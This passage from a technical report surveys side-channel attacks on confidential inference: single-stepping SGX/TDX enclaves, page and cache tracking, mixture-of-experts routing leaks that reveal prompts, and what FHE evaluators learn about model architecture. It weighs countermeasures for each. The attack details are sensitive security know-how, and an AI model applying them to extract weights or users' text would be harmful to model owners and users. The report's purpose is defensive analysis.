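The same paper also tests a defence with lower overhead, adding a random delay to each call. The delays varied so much that a single measurement revealed little, but the average times still differed, at about 10.0 microseconds for ReLU, 12.4 for sigmoid and 14.5 for tanh. After about 2,000 measurements, an attacker could tell which function was running. Random delays are therefore a poor defence against a host that can run the model as often as it likes.

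The study covered single functions on one simple chip, with interrupts switched off. Server processors are more complicated, but they have vector instructions, which can select between results without a branch. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses these instructions in a branch-free ReLU for Intel servers. It also protects the step in which a language model picks its most probable next token, and this protection added less than 0.4% to the total time.

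Umar and colleagues treat sigmoid and softmax as already safe because they are fixed mathematical operations. The survey by Spielman and colleagues contradicts this for sigmoid in PyTorch, which both teams examined, so an owner would have to replace sigmoid too.

### Why equal instruction counts are not enough

If a programmer keeps the 11 outcomes separate and pads each one to, say, 40 instructions, the host counts 40 instructions every time. But if six of the outcomes use a function on one memory page and the other five use a function on another, the host can still tell the two groups apart by watching which page is accessed, which reveals up to one bit per call.

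Timing can separate the outcomes too, since 40 slow instructions take longer than 40 fast ones. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack, Nemesis, which measured how long an SGX enclave took to respond to each interrupt. The delay depended on the instruction that was running, and could reveal its type and sometimes something about the values it handled. Spielman and colleagues warn that branch-free vector code might leak this way.

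Even instruction counts are hard to equalise. The developers of wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, designed one routine to perform the same number of operations for every bit of a secret number. Earlier researchers found that the compiled program still differed by four instructions. When Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) compiled the same version for *AEX-NStep*, they found a difference of two. Code with a single path is safer than code with several paths of equal length.

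The wolfSSL case also shows why an owner can't rely on compiler settings, as does the microcontroller study. There, the compiler turned a conditional expression for ReLU into code without branches, but similar expressions did not give regular timing in the other four functions. The explicit bit operations the researchers used instead survived three levels of optimisation. They consider debug builds unsuitable and warn that whole-program optimisation may bring the branches back.

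The owner therefore has to inspect the machine code of the final build. Attestation then lets the owner release the weights only to an enclave running that exact build. The build must not contain a leaky fallback that the host could trigger, like the one in PyTorch's softmax.

### Table lookups

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. It usually looks up the embedding in a table with one row per token, so a host that sees which row the program reads also learns the token. Umar and colleagues compared several ways of hiding the row and presented their system, SecEmb, at the HPCA computer architecture conference in 2025.

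The simplest method, a linear scan, reads the whole table every time and keeps only the row it needs. Another is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles and re-encrypts the data at each access so that the addresses reveal almost nothing. The tests covered two versions of ORAM, Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM. They also covered deep hash embedding, which replaces the table with a small neural network that computes each embedding from the token's number, using the same arithmetic for every token.

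GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million weights, ran in an SGX enclave on an Intel Ice Lake server. Each prompt had 256 tokens.

| Method | Time to process the prompt | Time per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 184 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Linear scan | 535 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 190 ms | 38.9 ms |

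Deep hash embedding gave the best overall result, adding 2% to 5% to the total time and 4% to the model's memory use. But the owner has to retrain the whole model to use it, and GPT-2 became slightly worse at predicting text (its perplexity rose from 14.6 to 15.0). Circuit ORAM needs no retraining and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it added 38% to memory use.

The slowdown is much greater for recommendation systems, which have many large tables of users and products. On one public advertising data set, the unprotected model took 2 milliseconds to answer a batch of requests and a linear scan took 45 seconds. The best method scanned the small tables and computed the embeddings for the large ones. It took 17.5 milliseconds, almost nine times as long as the unprotected model, with no loss of accuracy. It also reduced the model from 12 gigabytes to 36 megabytes by eliminating the large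 tables.

These methods protect the user's input. They do little for the model's owner, because two models with the same architecture but different weights read the same rows for the same text. Umar and colleagues do not try to hide the architecture, the length of the prompt or the number of requests in a batch. They also assume the tokenizer runs on the user's device.

If the tokenizer runs in the enclave, its table needs protection too. Hornetz and colleagues, who had recovered prompts from this table, tested an oblivious replacement for Llama 3.2 on a desktop processor. Lookups took between 52 and 369 times as long, but each token still took only microseconds, which is very little compared with running the model. The oblivious table requires all entries to have the same length, so the researchers also looked at leaving out the longest tokens. A limit of 32 bytes excluded 3,976 of the more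 than 128,000 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of a large sample of Wikipedia text.

Hiding all of a program's memory accesses takes far more time. Umar and colleagues cite two general systems that slow programs down by a factor of 40 to 400. Most neural networks don't need this, because matrix multiplication already reads memory in a fixed order. The exceptions are models that save time by skipping some of the work depending on the values, and earlier researchers have inferred weights from the memory accesses of such a model. The owner can close this leak by making the model do all the work every time, but a layer that normally skips 90% of its multiplications would then have to do ten times as many.

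### Message, batch and memory sizes

An owner can hide the exact size of a model by padding the encrypted file. If the owner rounds every file up to the next power of two, a 140-gigabyte file becomes 256 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the host learns only that the model has between 64 and 128 billion weights.

This takes 83% more storage, but the slowdown matters more. A host that watches memory pages would notice if the program skipped the dummy data, so the program has to read it along with the real weights. Large language models often spend most of their time reading weights from memory, and such a model would take up to 83% longer to produce each token.

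Servers also process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. To hide the variation, a server could always run a batch of eight and fill the empty places with dummy requests. Measurements of unprotected GPT-2 by Umar and colleagues give an idea of the slowdown. Going from one request to eight raised the time to process the prompt from 184 to 1,943 milliseconds, and the time for each new token from 37 to 74 milliseconds. A customer alone on the server would therefore wait more than ten times as long for an answer to begin, and twice as long for each token after that.

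Padding the messages adds a few kilobytes of text, which hardly matters. But the time a model takes also reveals the length of its answer. To hide this, padding a 50-token GPT-2 answer to 500 tokens would make the customer wait 18.6 seconds instead of 1.9.

Message lengths and batch sizes reveal something about the customers and how busy the service is, but nothing about the weights. A model owner worried only about weight theft can leave the lengths and batch sizes visible.

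### Dummy layers and operations

The dummy arithmetic in the microcontroller method hides which activation function a network uses, which is a small part of the architecture. It takes up to 99 clock cycles per call.

Disguising whole layers takes much more work. To make a layer with 1,000 outputs look like one with 2,000, the program has to compute 1,000 dummy outputs, which doubles the multiplications and memory. Adding 12 dummy layers to a network with 20 similar layers makes it 60% slower. The dummy work also has to use the same parts of the processor as real work, or an attack like GateBleed can tell the two apart.

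Dummy layers give the owner little protection because, as Park and colleagues explained, the host can still work out the padded architecture, and a substitute model with some superfluous layers can still learn the task. They make sense mainly for an owner whose exact design is a trade secret. An owner who builds on a public architecture has no design to hide and can avoid the overhead.

### Protections against single-stepping

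Single-stepping works because the host can slow down the enclave's next instruction enough for a timer interrupt to hit it reliably. On SGX, Intel's AEX-Notify counters this by running a trusted routine after every interruption. The routine loads the memory that the next instruction needs, so the instruction finishes quickly. It also randomly adds a small delay half the time. Because the routine runs only after interruptions, it runs fairly rarely in an enclave that nobody is attacking.

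Constable and colleagues, several of whom work at Intel, tested it on servers with Ice Lake and Coffee Lake E processors. The host's timer typically missed by 40 clock cycles or more, while the target instruction took only five. They hit that instruction 4% of the time, or 22% when they also disturbed the cache. Even at 22%, the chance of stepping correctly through 20 instructions in a row is about one in ten trillion.

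AEX Notify doesn't protect every enclave. According to LinuxSecurity's *Intel AEX Notify Support Prepped For Linux*, newer Intel processors include it, and some older ones get it through a microcode update. The enclave's own software must also enable it.

Dutly and colleagues later showed that a host can learn a lot without stepping through the enclave exactly one instruction at a time. AEX-Notify is also supposed to hide whether an interruption hit the enclave's program or the trusted routine, but they could tell which it hit when the processor used hyperthreading, which lets two programs share one core. They could then count interruptions and average the counts over many runs. With 40 measurements of each branch, they could tell two branches apart about 70% of the time when the branches differed by one instruction, and 95% of the time when they differed by six.

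AEX-Notify still made the attacks far slower. Recovering a six-letter secret took eight hours and almost 3.5 million interruptions, compared with less than a second and 73 interruptions in an unprotected enclave. The attacks also recovered a signing key from an old version of wolfSSL after less than six hours of collecting signatures. None of them targeted a neural network.

Turning off hyperthreading makes this kind of attack harder, and a model owner can check the setting through attestation. But doing so slows down the whole machine, including other customers' programs. Single-path code is a better defense where possible, because it leaves no difference to count. It doesn't hide the architecture, though, so AEX-Notify remains useful for that. Park and colleagues reconstructed architectures by timing almost every instruction. Dutly and colleagues expect that their own method may not support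 measurements that fine, partly because it has to switch off the processor's caches.

Intel's TDX intervenes only when it detects suspicious interruptions, and TDXdown evades this detection by changing the processor's clock speed. This does not work against AEX-Notify, which responds to every interruption, and TDXdown suggests that Intel could copy AEX-Notify's design for TDX.

### Page accesses and cache lines

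Neither AEX-Notify nor the TDX countermeasure stops a host from blocking memory pages and recording which ones the enclave tries to use. Constable and colleagues explicitly leave page faults out of scope. Dutly and colleagues describe TLBlur, a research system that extends AEX-Notify to load the pages the enclave has used recently, so that the host sees a blurred sequence of pages instead of an exact one.

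Hornetz and colleagues point out that many virtual machines never need the TDX interface through which the host blocks pages, and suggest letting their owners switch it off, which TDX does not currently allow. They also propose letting the cache hold several differently encrypted versions of the same address to make cache attacks harder, but that would require new hardware.

Until then, protection has to come from software that reads the same pages and cache lines for every input and every set of weights.

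### Encrypted memory

Dummy instructions don't help against a host that watches whether encrypted values change, because the leak comes from the values the program writes. The simplest remedy is to stop the host's software from reading the encrypted memory. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding does this, and so does TDX, which returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read it. Neither protects against someone who attaches equipment to the memory.

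A program can also protect itself with fresh masking, which combines each value with a new random number, called a mask, before writing it to memory. The program stores the mask elsewhere and removes it when it needs the value again. Suppose a program writes 0 twice to the same address. Without masks, the ciphertext stays the same, which reveals that the two values were equal. If the program adds 5 to the first value and 9 to the second, it writes 5 and then 9, so the ciphertext changes.

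Masking hides these repetitions even from someone with physical access, but every masked value needs a new random number and extra memory. The weights don't need masks because the program writes them to memory only once. The overhead depends on how often the program writes intermediate results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1,000 masks if the program stores each finished output once, but a million if it stores the running total after every multiplication.

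The available hardware protections differ by processor:

| Protection | Where it is available | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AEX-Notify | SGX on newer Intel processors and some older ones | Record page accesses and cache lines, and count interruptions approximately if hyperthreading is on |
| TDX single-stepping countermeasure | Intel servers with TDX, including the Sapphire, Emerald and Granite Rapids generations | Record page accesses and cache lines, and single-step with the published bypasses |
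| TDX fixed pattern for protected memory | The same Intel servers | Read the ciphertext with physical equipment |
| Ciphertext Hiding | AMD Zen 5 servers with SEV-SNP, when enabled | Record page accesses, and read the ciphertext with physical equipment |

### Limits on inputs and requests

A service can also make attacks harder by refusing extreme inputs or limiting how many requests it accepts. Spielman and colleagues regard such measures as a supplement to secure code, and the number of requests that known attacks need supports their view. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would lengthen the attack on the insurance network from a few hours to 24 days. Under the same limit, copying the largest decision tree in the TrEEStealer experiments would take three weeks, but an attacker could copy the smallest on the first day with 55 requests. HyperTheft sent its victims no requests, so a limit would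 not affect it.

Limiting suspicious interruptions has similar problems. Constable and colleagues note that harmless programs sometimes cause bursts of interruptions, which set off false alarms. A strict limit could also miss a patient attacker, since one method that Dutly and colleagues tested can work with at most one interruption per measurement.

The operator can ignore a limit that its own software enforces. If the enclave keeps the count in its memory, the operator can erase it by restarting the enclave. The owner could instead keep the count on the key server, provided the operator doesn't control that server. An enclave has to contact the key server for the weights each time it starts, so the server can also limit restarts.

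## Do the findings carry over to large language models on confidential GPUs?

The published attacks on weights do not carry over directly. They relied on interrupting a processor, reading its performance counters or watching its encrypted memory change, and none of these techniques, as published, reaches the arithmetic on a GPU in confidential mode. A limited search of public research up to 6 December 2026 found no report of anyone recovering weights or architecture from such a GPU. This is weak evidence of safety, because researchers have examined few confidential GPUs and cannot inspect much of their software. The user's text is more exposed than the weights, since large language models still perform the steps that leak it.

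### How a confidential GPU service works

A confidential GPU service pairs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor with one or more GPUs that only this virtual machine can use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia connects the two. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key. The virtual machine then checks the GPU's attestation, and the GPU runs programs only after that check succeeds.

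The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link itself and work without the buffer if the main processor also supports link encryption.

The weights are unencrypted once they reach the GPU, because a GPU has to hold data unencrypted to compute on it (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). A firewall in the GPU keeps the host out of the protected part of the GPU's memory. The memory chips also sit in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap them. Gu and colleagues, like Nvidia, treat such physical attacks as out of scope.

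The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, this traffic is unencrypted even in the confidential mode for eight GPUs, but Blackwell encrypts it. The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic excludes the security of connections between accelerators from its scope.

Confidential mode is fast enough for large models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% for well-configured inference. They studied only speed and assumed the security guarantee holds.

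### What the host can still see

Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. It also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers and disables program-tracing tools, according to Asad and Grunseid. Nvidia offers a separate developer mode, CC-DevTools, in which the counters work and the protections are off. The host sends the commands that switch confidential mode on and off, so a model owner's key server has to check the mode in the attestation before it releases the weights.

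Gu and colleagues tested what remains visible on an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. They recorded the driver's traffic with the GPU and read the GPU's control registers as a hostile host would.

| Information | What the host can learn in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Contents of GPU memory | Blocked by the firewall |
| Control registers | Only 0.02% return a value other than zero, compared with 7.94% in ordinary mode |
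| Performance counters | Disabled |
| Management commands to the GPU | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and message headers readable |
| Transfers through the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less |
| Memory faults on the GPU | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when the GPU records one |
| Commands that erase GPU memory | Readable, though the host cannot alter them undetected |
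| Launches of GPU programs | Unknown |

Some of the plaintext headers reveal the type of command with high accuracy. Gu and colleagues warn that the remaining metadata and timing could let a host infer what a computation is doing, and in some cases reorder or repeat commands. They recommend encrypting the metadata and making the commands run in constant time. They did not try to recover a model, and most of the visible commands manage the GPU's resources rather than do arithmetic on weights.

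The last row of the table matters most to a model owner. A language model runs on a GPU as a long series of small programs called kernels. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running them, also transfers the weights to the GPU. Because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, Gu and colleagues could only reason about what Nvidia would have to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each kernel launch, which they attribute to an encrypted command channel. Neither study establishes whether the host can count or time individual launches.

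Software can also send many launches to the GPU as one package. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitated a 36-layer language model and needed about 181 launches for each step of text generation. Each step took 2.41 times as long as in ordinary mode when the launches were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were packaged together. Packaging should also leave a host with fewer events to observe, although nobody in these studies tested it as a defence.

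Nvidia's own discussion of side channels, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, covers remote management hardware, a debugging port and performance counters, but not the timing and message headers that Gu and colleagues observed.

None of these protections covers the main processor, which still prepares the input and controls the GPU. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues) reports that Intel restricts the host's access to an enclave's performance counters, whereas AMD exposes them, at least before Zen 5. On an older AMD server, the host may therefore still be able to read the processor's counters even when the confidential GPU's counters are switched off.

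### How a modern model differs from the published victims

Researchers have recovered neural-network weights from real SGX enclaves only for very small models. The clearest case is the insurance network that Spielman and colleagues attacked. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models that Asad and Grunseid ran in confidential mode, is an example of how different current systems are.

| | Insurance network | MiniMax-M2.7 |
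|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2,221, of which the attack targeted 1,200 | About 229 billion, of which 6 billion are used for each token |
| Number format | Four bytes per weight | About half a byte per weight |
| Hardware | Main processor with SGX | Up to eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and a TDX virtual machine |
| Input | 11 numbers chosen by the attacker | Text |
| Requests handled together | One | Many |

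Several of the differences remove a known leak, at least for work done on the GPU. Single-stepping interrupts the main processor, so it cannot count the instructions an activation function runs on the GPU. The attack on the insurance network also needed inputs far outside the normal range. Customers of a language model send words, which the model's embedding table turns into numbers, so an attacker cannot set the numbers directly.

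Encryption in transit blocks two more kinds of attack. Gu and colleagues cite the earlier attacks DeepSniffer and Hermes, which rebuilt neural networks by recording traffic on unprotected memory or GPU connections. Confidential mode encrypts the traffic those attacks read. It also avoids the repeated ciphertext that HyperTheft exploited in AMD's encrypted memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia mixes a new number into the encryption of every message, so the same data produces different ciphertext each time.

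These protections cover only the GPU. Some services keep part of a large model in the main processor's memory or run some layers on that processor, and those layers are exposed to the leaks described in earlier sections.

Other leaks found on CPUs have not been tested on GPUs. Spielman and colleagues surveyed activation functions written for CPUs, so their results do not show whether the GPU versions take the same path for every input. THOR's value-dependent timing differences came from Intel's AMX and are not evidence for or against similar differences in Nvidia's matrix units.

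A low-precision number format could make weights easier or harder to recover. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values, so each weight contains much less information than in a four-byte format. But rounding hides small differences from an attacker, as Qaiss and colleagues found in simulated power attacks. None of the weight-recovery experiments described so far used a four-bit model.

Batching mixes the work of many customers, which should blur measurements of any one request, but it is weak protection because a server with little traffic may process a request alone. A model's size is not a defence by itself either. MiniMax-M2.7 has about 190 million times as many weights as the first layer of the insurance network, so any slow method of recovering them would take much longer, but a leak in one layer would still exist.

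A model's architecture is harder to hide than its weights. Confidential mode does not hide the size of the encrypted weight file or the number of GPUs the owner rents. It also does not affect NightVision, which requires only the model's answers and response times.

### What still leaks about the user's text

A language model's tokenizer usually runs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Hornetz and colleagues point out that confidential GPUs therefore don't protect against TDXRay, which recovered prompts from the tokenizer's memory accesses. They informed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies in November 2025.

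Mixture-of-experts models, which include many large language models, add a second leak. A small part called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores, so which experts run depends on the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much the choices reveal. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that each choose four of 32 experts for every token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the choices for one token can carry at most

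24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

of information. Some choices are much more common than others, and the measured frequencies lower the limit to 206 bits. Picking out one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. Much of the information in the choices is repeated between layers or reflects the surrounding text, but enough remained to identify most tokens. Given only the choices, a decoder trained on 100 million tokens of other text correctly recovered 91.2% of tokens in passages of 32 tokens.

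That figure is for an attacker who already has a complete and accurate record of the choices. Nuriyev and Kulp did not collect one through a side channel, and they did not systematically test longer passages or other models. Random errors in the record made the decoder less accurate but did not stop it from working.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed routing through hardware. They attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of 64 experts for each token, and reported success rates of 99.8% for inferring private details in health records and 92.8% for reconstructing the model's responses. They used two methods on the GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000. One read performance counters, which full confidential mode disables, so that result should not carry over to a confidential GPU. The other used the cache that stores recent address translations, and this method has not been tested on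 a confidential GPU.

Ding and colleagues also found that the model groups a prompt's tokens by expert before processing them, so an observer sees how many tokens each expert received but not which ones. A server that batches several customers' prompts would mix their tokens in the same way. The model generates its answer one token at a time, which gives an observer a more precise record if the server is handling only one request.

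Developers can hide the routing by running every expert for every token, but DeepSeek-V2 Lite would then do almost eleven times as much computation in its expert layers. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest defenses that need less computation, such as adding randomness to the routing or periodically renumbering the experts, but have not measured how well these work or how they affect the model's answers.

Kalyanapu and colleagues showed with GateBleed that routing can also reveal information about training data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examines whether routing records show that a particular text was in a model's private fine-tuning data.

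None of these studies extracts weights. The router's choices depend on its weights as well as on the text, but the studies aim to recover text or determine whether particular data was used in training. Nuriyev and Kulp also assume the attacker can train on a model of the same family.

### The nearest results on GPUs

The GPU attack that comes closest to recovering a model's architecture can identify a known model but does not reveal the layers of an unfamiliar one. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak in Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Customers who use separate partitions of one GPU share the hardware that tracks memory accesses. The attack used this shared hardware to fingerprint language models and measure the lengths of their inputs and outputs.

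*Behind Bars*, by a separate team (Gu, Levine and colleagues), reports a side channel through the cache of a partitioned GPU. Both attacks work only when several customers share a GPU. The confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe give each virtual machine whole GPUs, so no other customer can use a partition of the same GPU.

Customers with separate GPUs may still share a server. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can detect when a model on another is using the server's main memory. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, answer lengths estimated from this signal had a rank correlation of 0.99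 with the real lengths. The signal could also be used to detect refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy if a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers.

Song and colleagues do not say that their machines ran in confidential mode. The attack worked only on models that moved data to main memory continuously, and it failed on about a third of fresh runs. A common production system with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably. When customers were placed on separate memory controllers, the attacker could only guess.

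NVLink can also leak. *NVBleed* (2025) distinguished 18 scientific and deep-learning applications by their activity on the link and found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Here too, the attack revealed which program was running but not the values inside it.

The lack of a published attack on weights may reflect the difficulty of the research as much as the strength of the design. Gu and colleagues list missing specifications, closed software and the system's complexity as obstacles to outside assessment. Their test machine could use only one confidential GPU at a time, so they did not test several working together, as the largest models require.

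### Anthropic's risk assessment

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires a confidential inference system to defend against attempts to extract a model's weights and architecture. Its risk assessment covers both systemic risks, which come from the underlying components, and introduced risks, which come from how the owner builds the service.

Leakage from a GPU is a systemic risk. The paper lists four ways an accelerator's protection could fail: an attacker might read protected memory through the main processor, turn debugging features or counters back on, use a side channel to learn what the memory contains, or load another program onto the accelerator. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these is or how much of a model it would expose, and by its own description, it is not a comprehensive security review.

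The paper advises owners to address systemic risks by watching for newly disclosed flaws and installing patches promptly. It also advises owners of models that need RAND's highest security level to employ experts to look for unknown flaws. Patching helps only when a vendor treats the problem as a flaw. Intel and AMD leave it to software developers to prevent much of the leakage through execution patterns, so a patch for it may never come.

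The more ordinary introduced risks include running an enclave in debug mode, bugs in the software that serves the model, a key server with overly permissive access rules, and a compromised build system. An attacker might also start an old enclave with a known flaw if the key server still releases keys to it. Even encrypted weights are worth guarding, because a thief could store them until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

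The assessment dates from June 2025, and the November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI fit this second list closely. Miller traces the NEAR AI breach to a function for updating a model's weights that could run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect that function. Volunteer reviewers had pointed this out in August, three months before the attack.

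## What does the evaluator of an encrypted circuit learn, and can it be hidden?

The evaluator of an FHE program learns the program's structure, which reveals most of the model's architecture. It learns nothing about encrypted weights from the way the program runs, unless someone used the weights' values to shorten the program. An owner who gives encrypted weights to a third party can partly disguise the architecture by rounding layers up to standard sizes, but this can nearly double the computation. Methods that hide the whole program are far too slow for a large language model.

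### Why encrypted weights cannot change the program's path

Since an FHE evaluator can't branch on encrypted values, a program that has to choose between two results x and y computes both and combines them using an encrypted bit b:

result = b × x + (1 − b) × y

The result is x if b is 1 and y if b is 0, but the evaluator performs the same operations in both cases. For the same reason, the evaluator has to run each loop a fixed number of times and make every comparison in a decision tree. The largest tree in the enclave attacks had 469 nodes, 234 of them comparisons. An ordinary program makes at most 32 of these comparisons for any one input, but an FHE program makes all 234.

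*mmFHE* (Ahmed, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this property for a system that analyses encrypted radar recordings to measure breathing and heart rate or to recognise gestures. Any two encrypted inputs of the same dimensions produce the same sequence of operations and memory addresses. The cloud server holds the model's weights unencrypted, so the theorem protects only the user's recording. But the proof relies only on the operations being fixed by public settings, so the same reasoning applies to weights if the owner encrypts them.

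The evaluator also learns nothing more about the weights by measuring its own machine. Apart from random variation in the hardware, the running time, power consumption and cache activity depend only on the circuit, the public keys and the ciphertexts, which the evaluator already has. If two sets of weights w and w′ use the same circuit and the encryption is secure, nobody without the secret key can tell Enc(w) from Enc(w′), so they can't tell the resulting measurements apart either.

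Constant-time code in an enclave gives a weaker guarantee than FHE. HyperTheft and THOR both exploited hardware whose behaviour depended on the unencrypted values it was processing, and an FHE evaluator's hardware never processes unencrypted weights. FHE's guarantee still depends on correct software, and Ahmed and colleagues assume, without checking, that the FHE libraries they use are secure.

### What the evaluator can see

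An enclave's host has to infer the architecture from timings and memory accesses, but an FHE evaluator already has the list of operations.

Many recent systems for neural networks use CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. A CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of values in separate slots, and every operation acts on all the slots at once. The scheme offers only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts every value by the same number of slots. The evaluator needs evaluation keys, which help it process ciphertexts but can't decrypt them. Ahmed and colleagues explain that each rotation distance needs its own key.

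| What the evaluator sees | What it can reveal about the model |
|---|---|
| Operations and their order | Number, types and sizes of layers |
| Degrees of the polynomials that replace activation functions | Which function each polynomial approximates, and how precisely |
| Depth (successive multiplications) and bootstrapping steps | How deep the network is |
| Rotations and their keys | How the program arranges values, and often a layer's dimensions |
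| Encryption parameters | Limits on depth and on the range of values |
| Number and size of ciphertexts | Roughly how many values the model handles |

The operation counts alone can be quite specific. Reagen, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Cheetah*, give formulas for an encrypted fully connected layer with plain weights. If the ciphertext has n slots, and the layer's p inputs and q outputs each fit into one ciphertext, then the simplest version of the layer takes

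multiplications = p × q / n

rotations = p × q / n − 1 + log₂(n / q)

With 32,768 slots, the formulas give these counts:

| Layer | Multiplications | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs | 32 | 36 |
| 1,024 inputs, 2,048 outputs | 64 | 67 |
| 2,048 inputs, 1,024 outputs | 64 | 68 |

An enclave's host would have trouble distinguishing layers like the last two by running time or memory use. In the encrypted program they differ by one rotation, and the evaluator can count rotations exactly. None of these counts depends on the weights' values.

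### When the evaluator owns the model

In most current work on encrypted inference, the company that owns the model uses its unencrypted weights to process users' encrypted queries. *Fiona* (2026) describes this arrangement and treats the shape of the input as public.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SOSP operating systems conference, describes the fastest published system for large models. The system runs CKKS programs on several GPUs. The team tested it on 128-token inputs with BERT-Base, an older language model that classifies text, and Llama3-8B, which generates text. The Llama3-8B time covers only the work up to the first new token.

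| Model | Encrypted, one Nvidia B200 | Encrypted, eight B200s | Unencrypted, one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 28.3 s | 8.8 s | 0.005 s |
| Llama3-8B | 241 s | 43 s | 0.02 s |

Even with eight times as many GPUs, the encrypted versions took about 1,800 and 2,200 times as long as the unencrypted ones. Jayashankar and colleagues consider this too slow for most interactive services but practical for work such as analysing medical records or searching legal documents.

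Cerium also shows that the program depends little on the weights. Its compiler spent 11 minutes and 29 seconds preparing the program for Llama3-8B before any query arrived. The resulting list of GPU operations can serve many queries. It can also serve many layers of the same shape, because the software only has to point it to different weights in memory.

Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the architecture is public. They exclude from their threat model everything the execution pattern exposes, including input size, the number of tokens generated and the model's identity. This is reasonable for a company running its own model, but the leakage still affects its users, who may not want the company to know how long their documents are or which model they chose.

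The exclusions matter more if the company rents its servers. The weights are then unencrypted on someone else's machine, and FHE does not protect them from that machine's operator. *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, an article by the FHE software company Zama, recommends keeping the weights unencrypted on a server that the model's owner trusts, and acknowledges that this is arguably weaker protection than cryptography would give.

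### When a third party evaluates encrypted weights

The owner can also encrypt the weights. *FHEON* (2025) outlines an arrangement in which a cloud server stores an encrypted model, a user sends encrypted data, and the server returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt.

Zama says this takes much more computation, partly because the owner and the user each have their own key. The scheme has to calculate with ciphertexts under both keys and still produce an answer that the user can decrypt alone. Every multiplication by a weight also becomes a multiplication of two ciphertexts, which Zama describes as orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. Encrypting the weights does not stop a customer from learning about the model from its answers.

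The gap between the two kinds of multiplication may be smaller than Zama suggests. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication Using Homomorphic Encryption* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiplying two ciphertexts took 20.9 milliseconds, about five times as long as the 4.1 milliseconds for multiplying a ciphertext by plain values. The same multiplication without encryption took 0.035 milliseconds.

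Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Before a CKKS program can use plain weights, it must convert them into polynomials with very large coefficients. For Llama3-8B, these take up 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced this to 982 gigabytes by storing repeated values only once, but encrypting the weights would add randomness that destroys the repetition. A ciphertext also needs two polynomials where a plain vector needs one, so with the same arrangement of values the encrypted weights would take up about 224 terabytes. A different arrangement could need less memory, but probably more rotations.

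Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023), who present the *HE-MAN* tools for encrypted inference, also consider sending an encrypted model to a cloud server. They argue that the server "cannot infer any private information" because it operates only on encrypted data. The claim is true of the weights but too strong if the architecture is also private, since the server must know which operations to perform. Azogagh, Delfour and Killijian point out in *Oblivious Turing Machine* that research on computing with encrypted data has often overlooked what the function itself reveals.

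Circuit privacy, as defined in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), protects the function only from the person who decrypts the result, so it does not hide the function from the evaluator.

### What the number of ciphertexts reveals

BERT-Base represents each token with 768 numbers, so an input of 128 tokens needs

128 × 768 = 98,304

numbers. Cerium's ciphertexts have 32,768 slots each, so these numbers fill exactly three.

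Suppose an evaluator sees three ciphertexts, each with room for 32,768 values, and knows that the program uses dense packing, filling each ciphertext before it starts the next. The program must be storing between 65,537 and 98,304 values, since fewer would fit in two ciphertexts and more would need a fourth. If the evaluator also knows that the input has 128 tokens, it can conclude that the model uses between 513 and 768 values per token.

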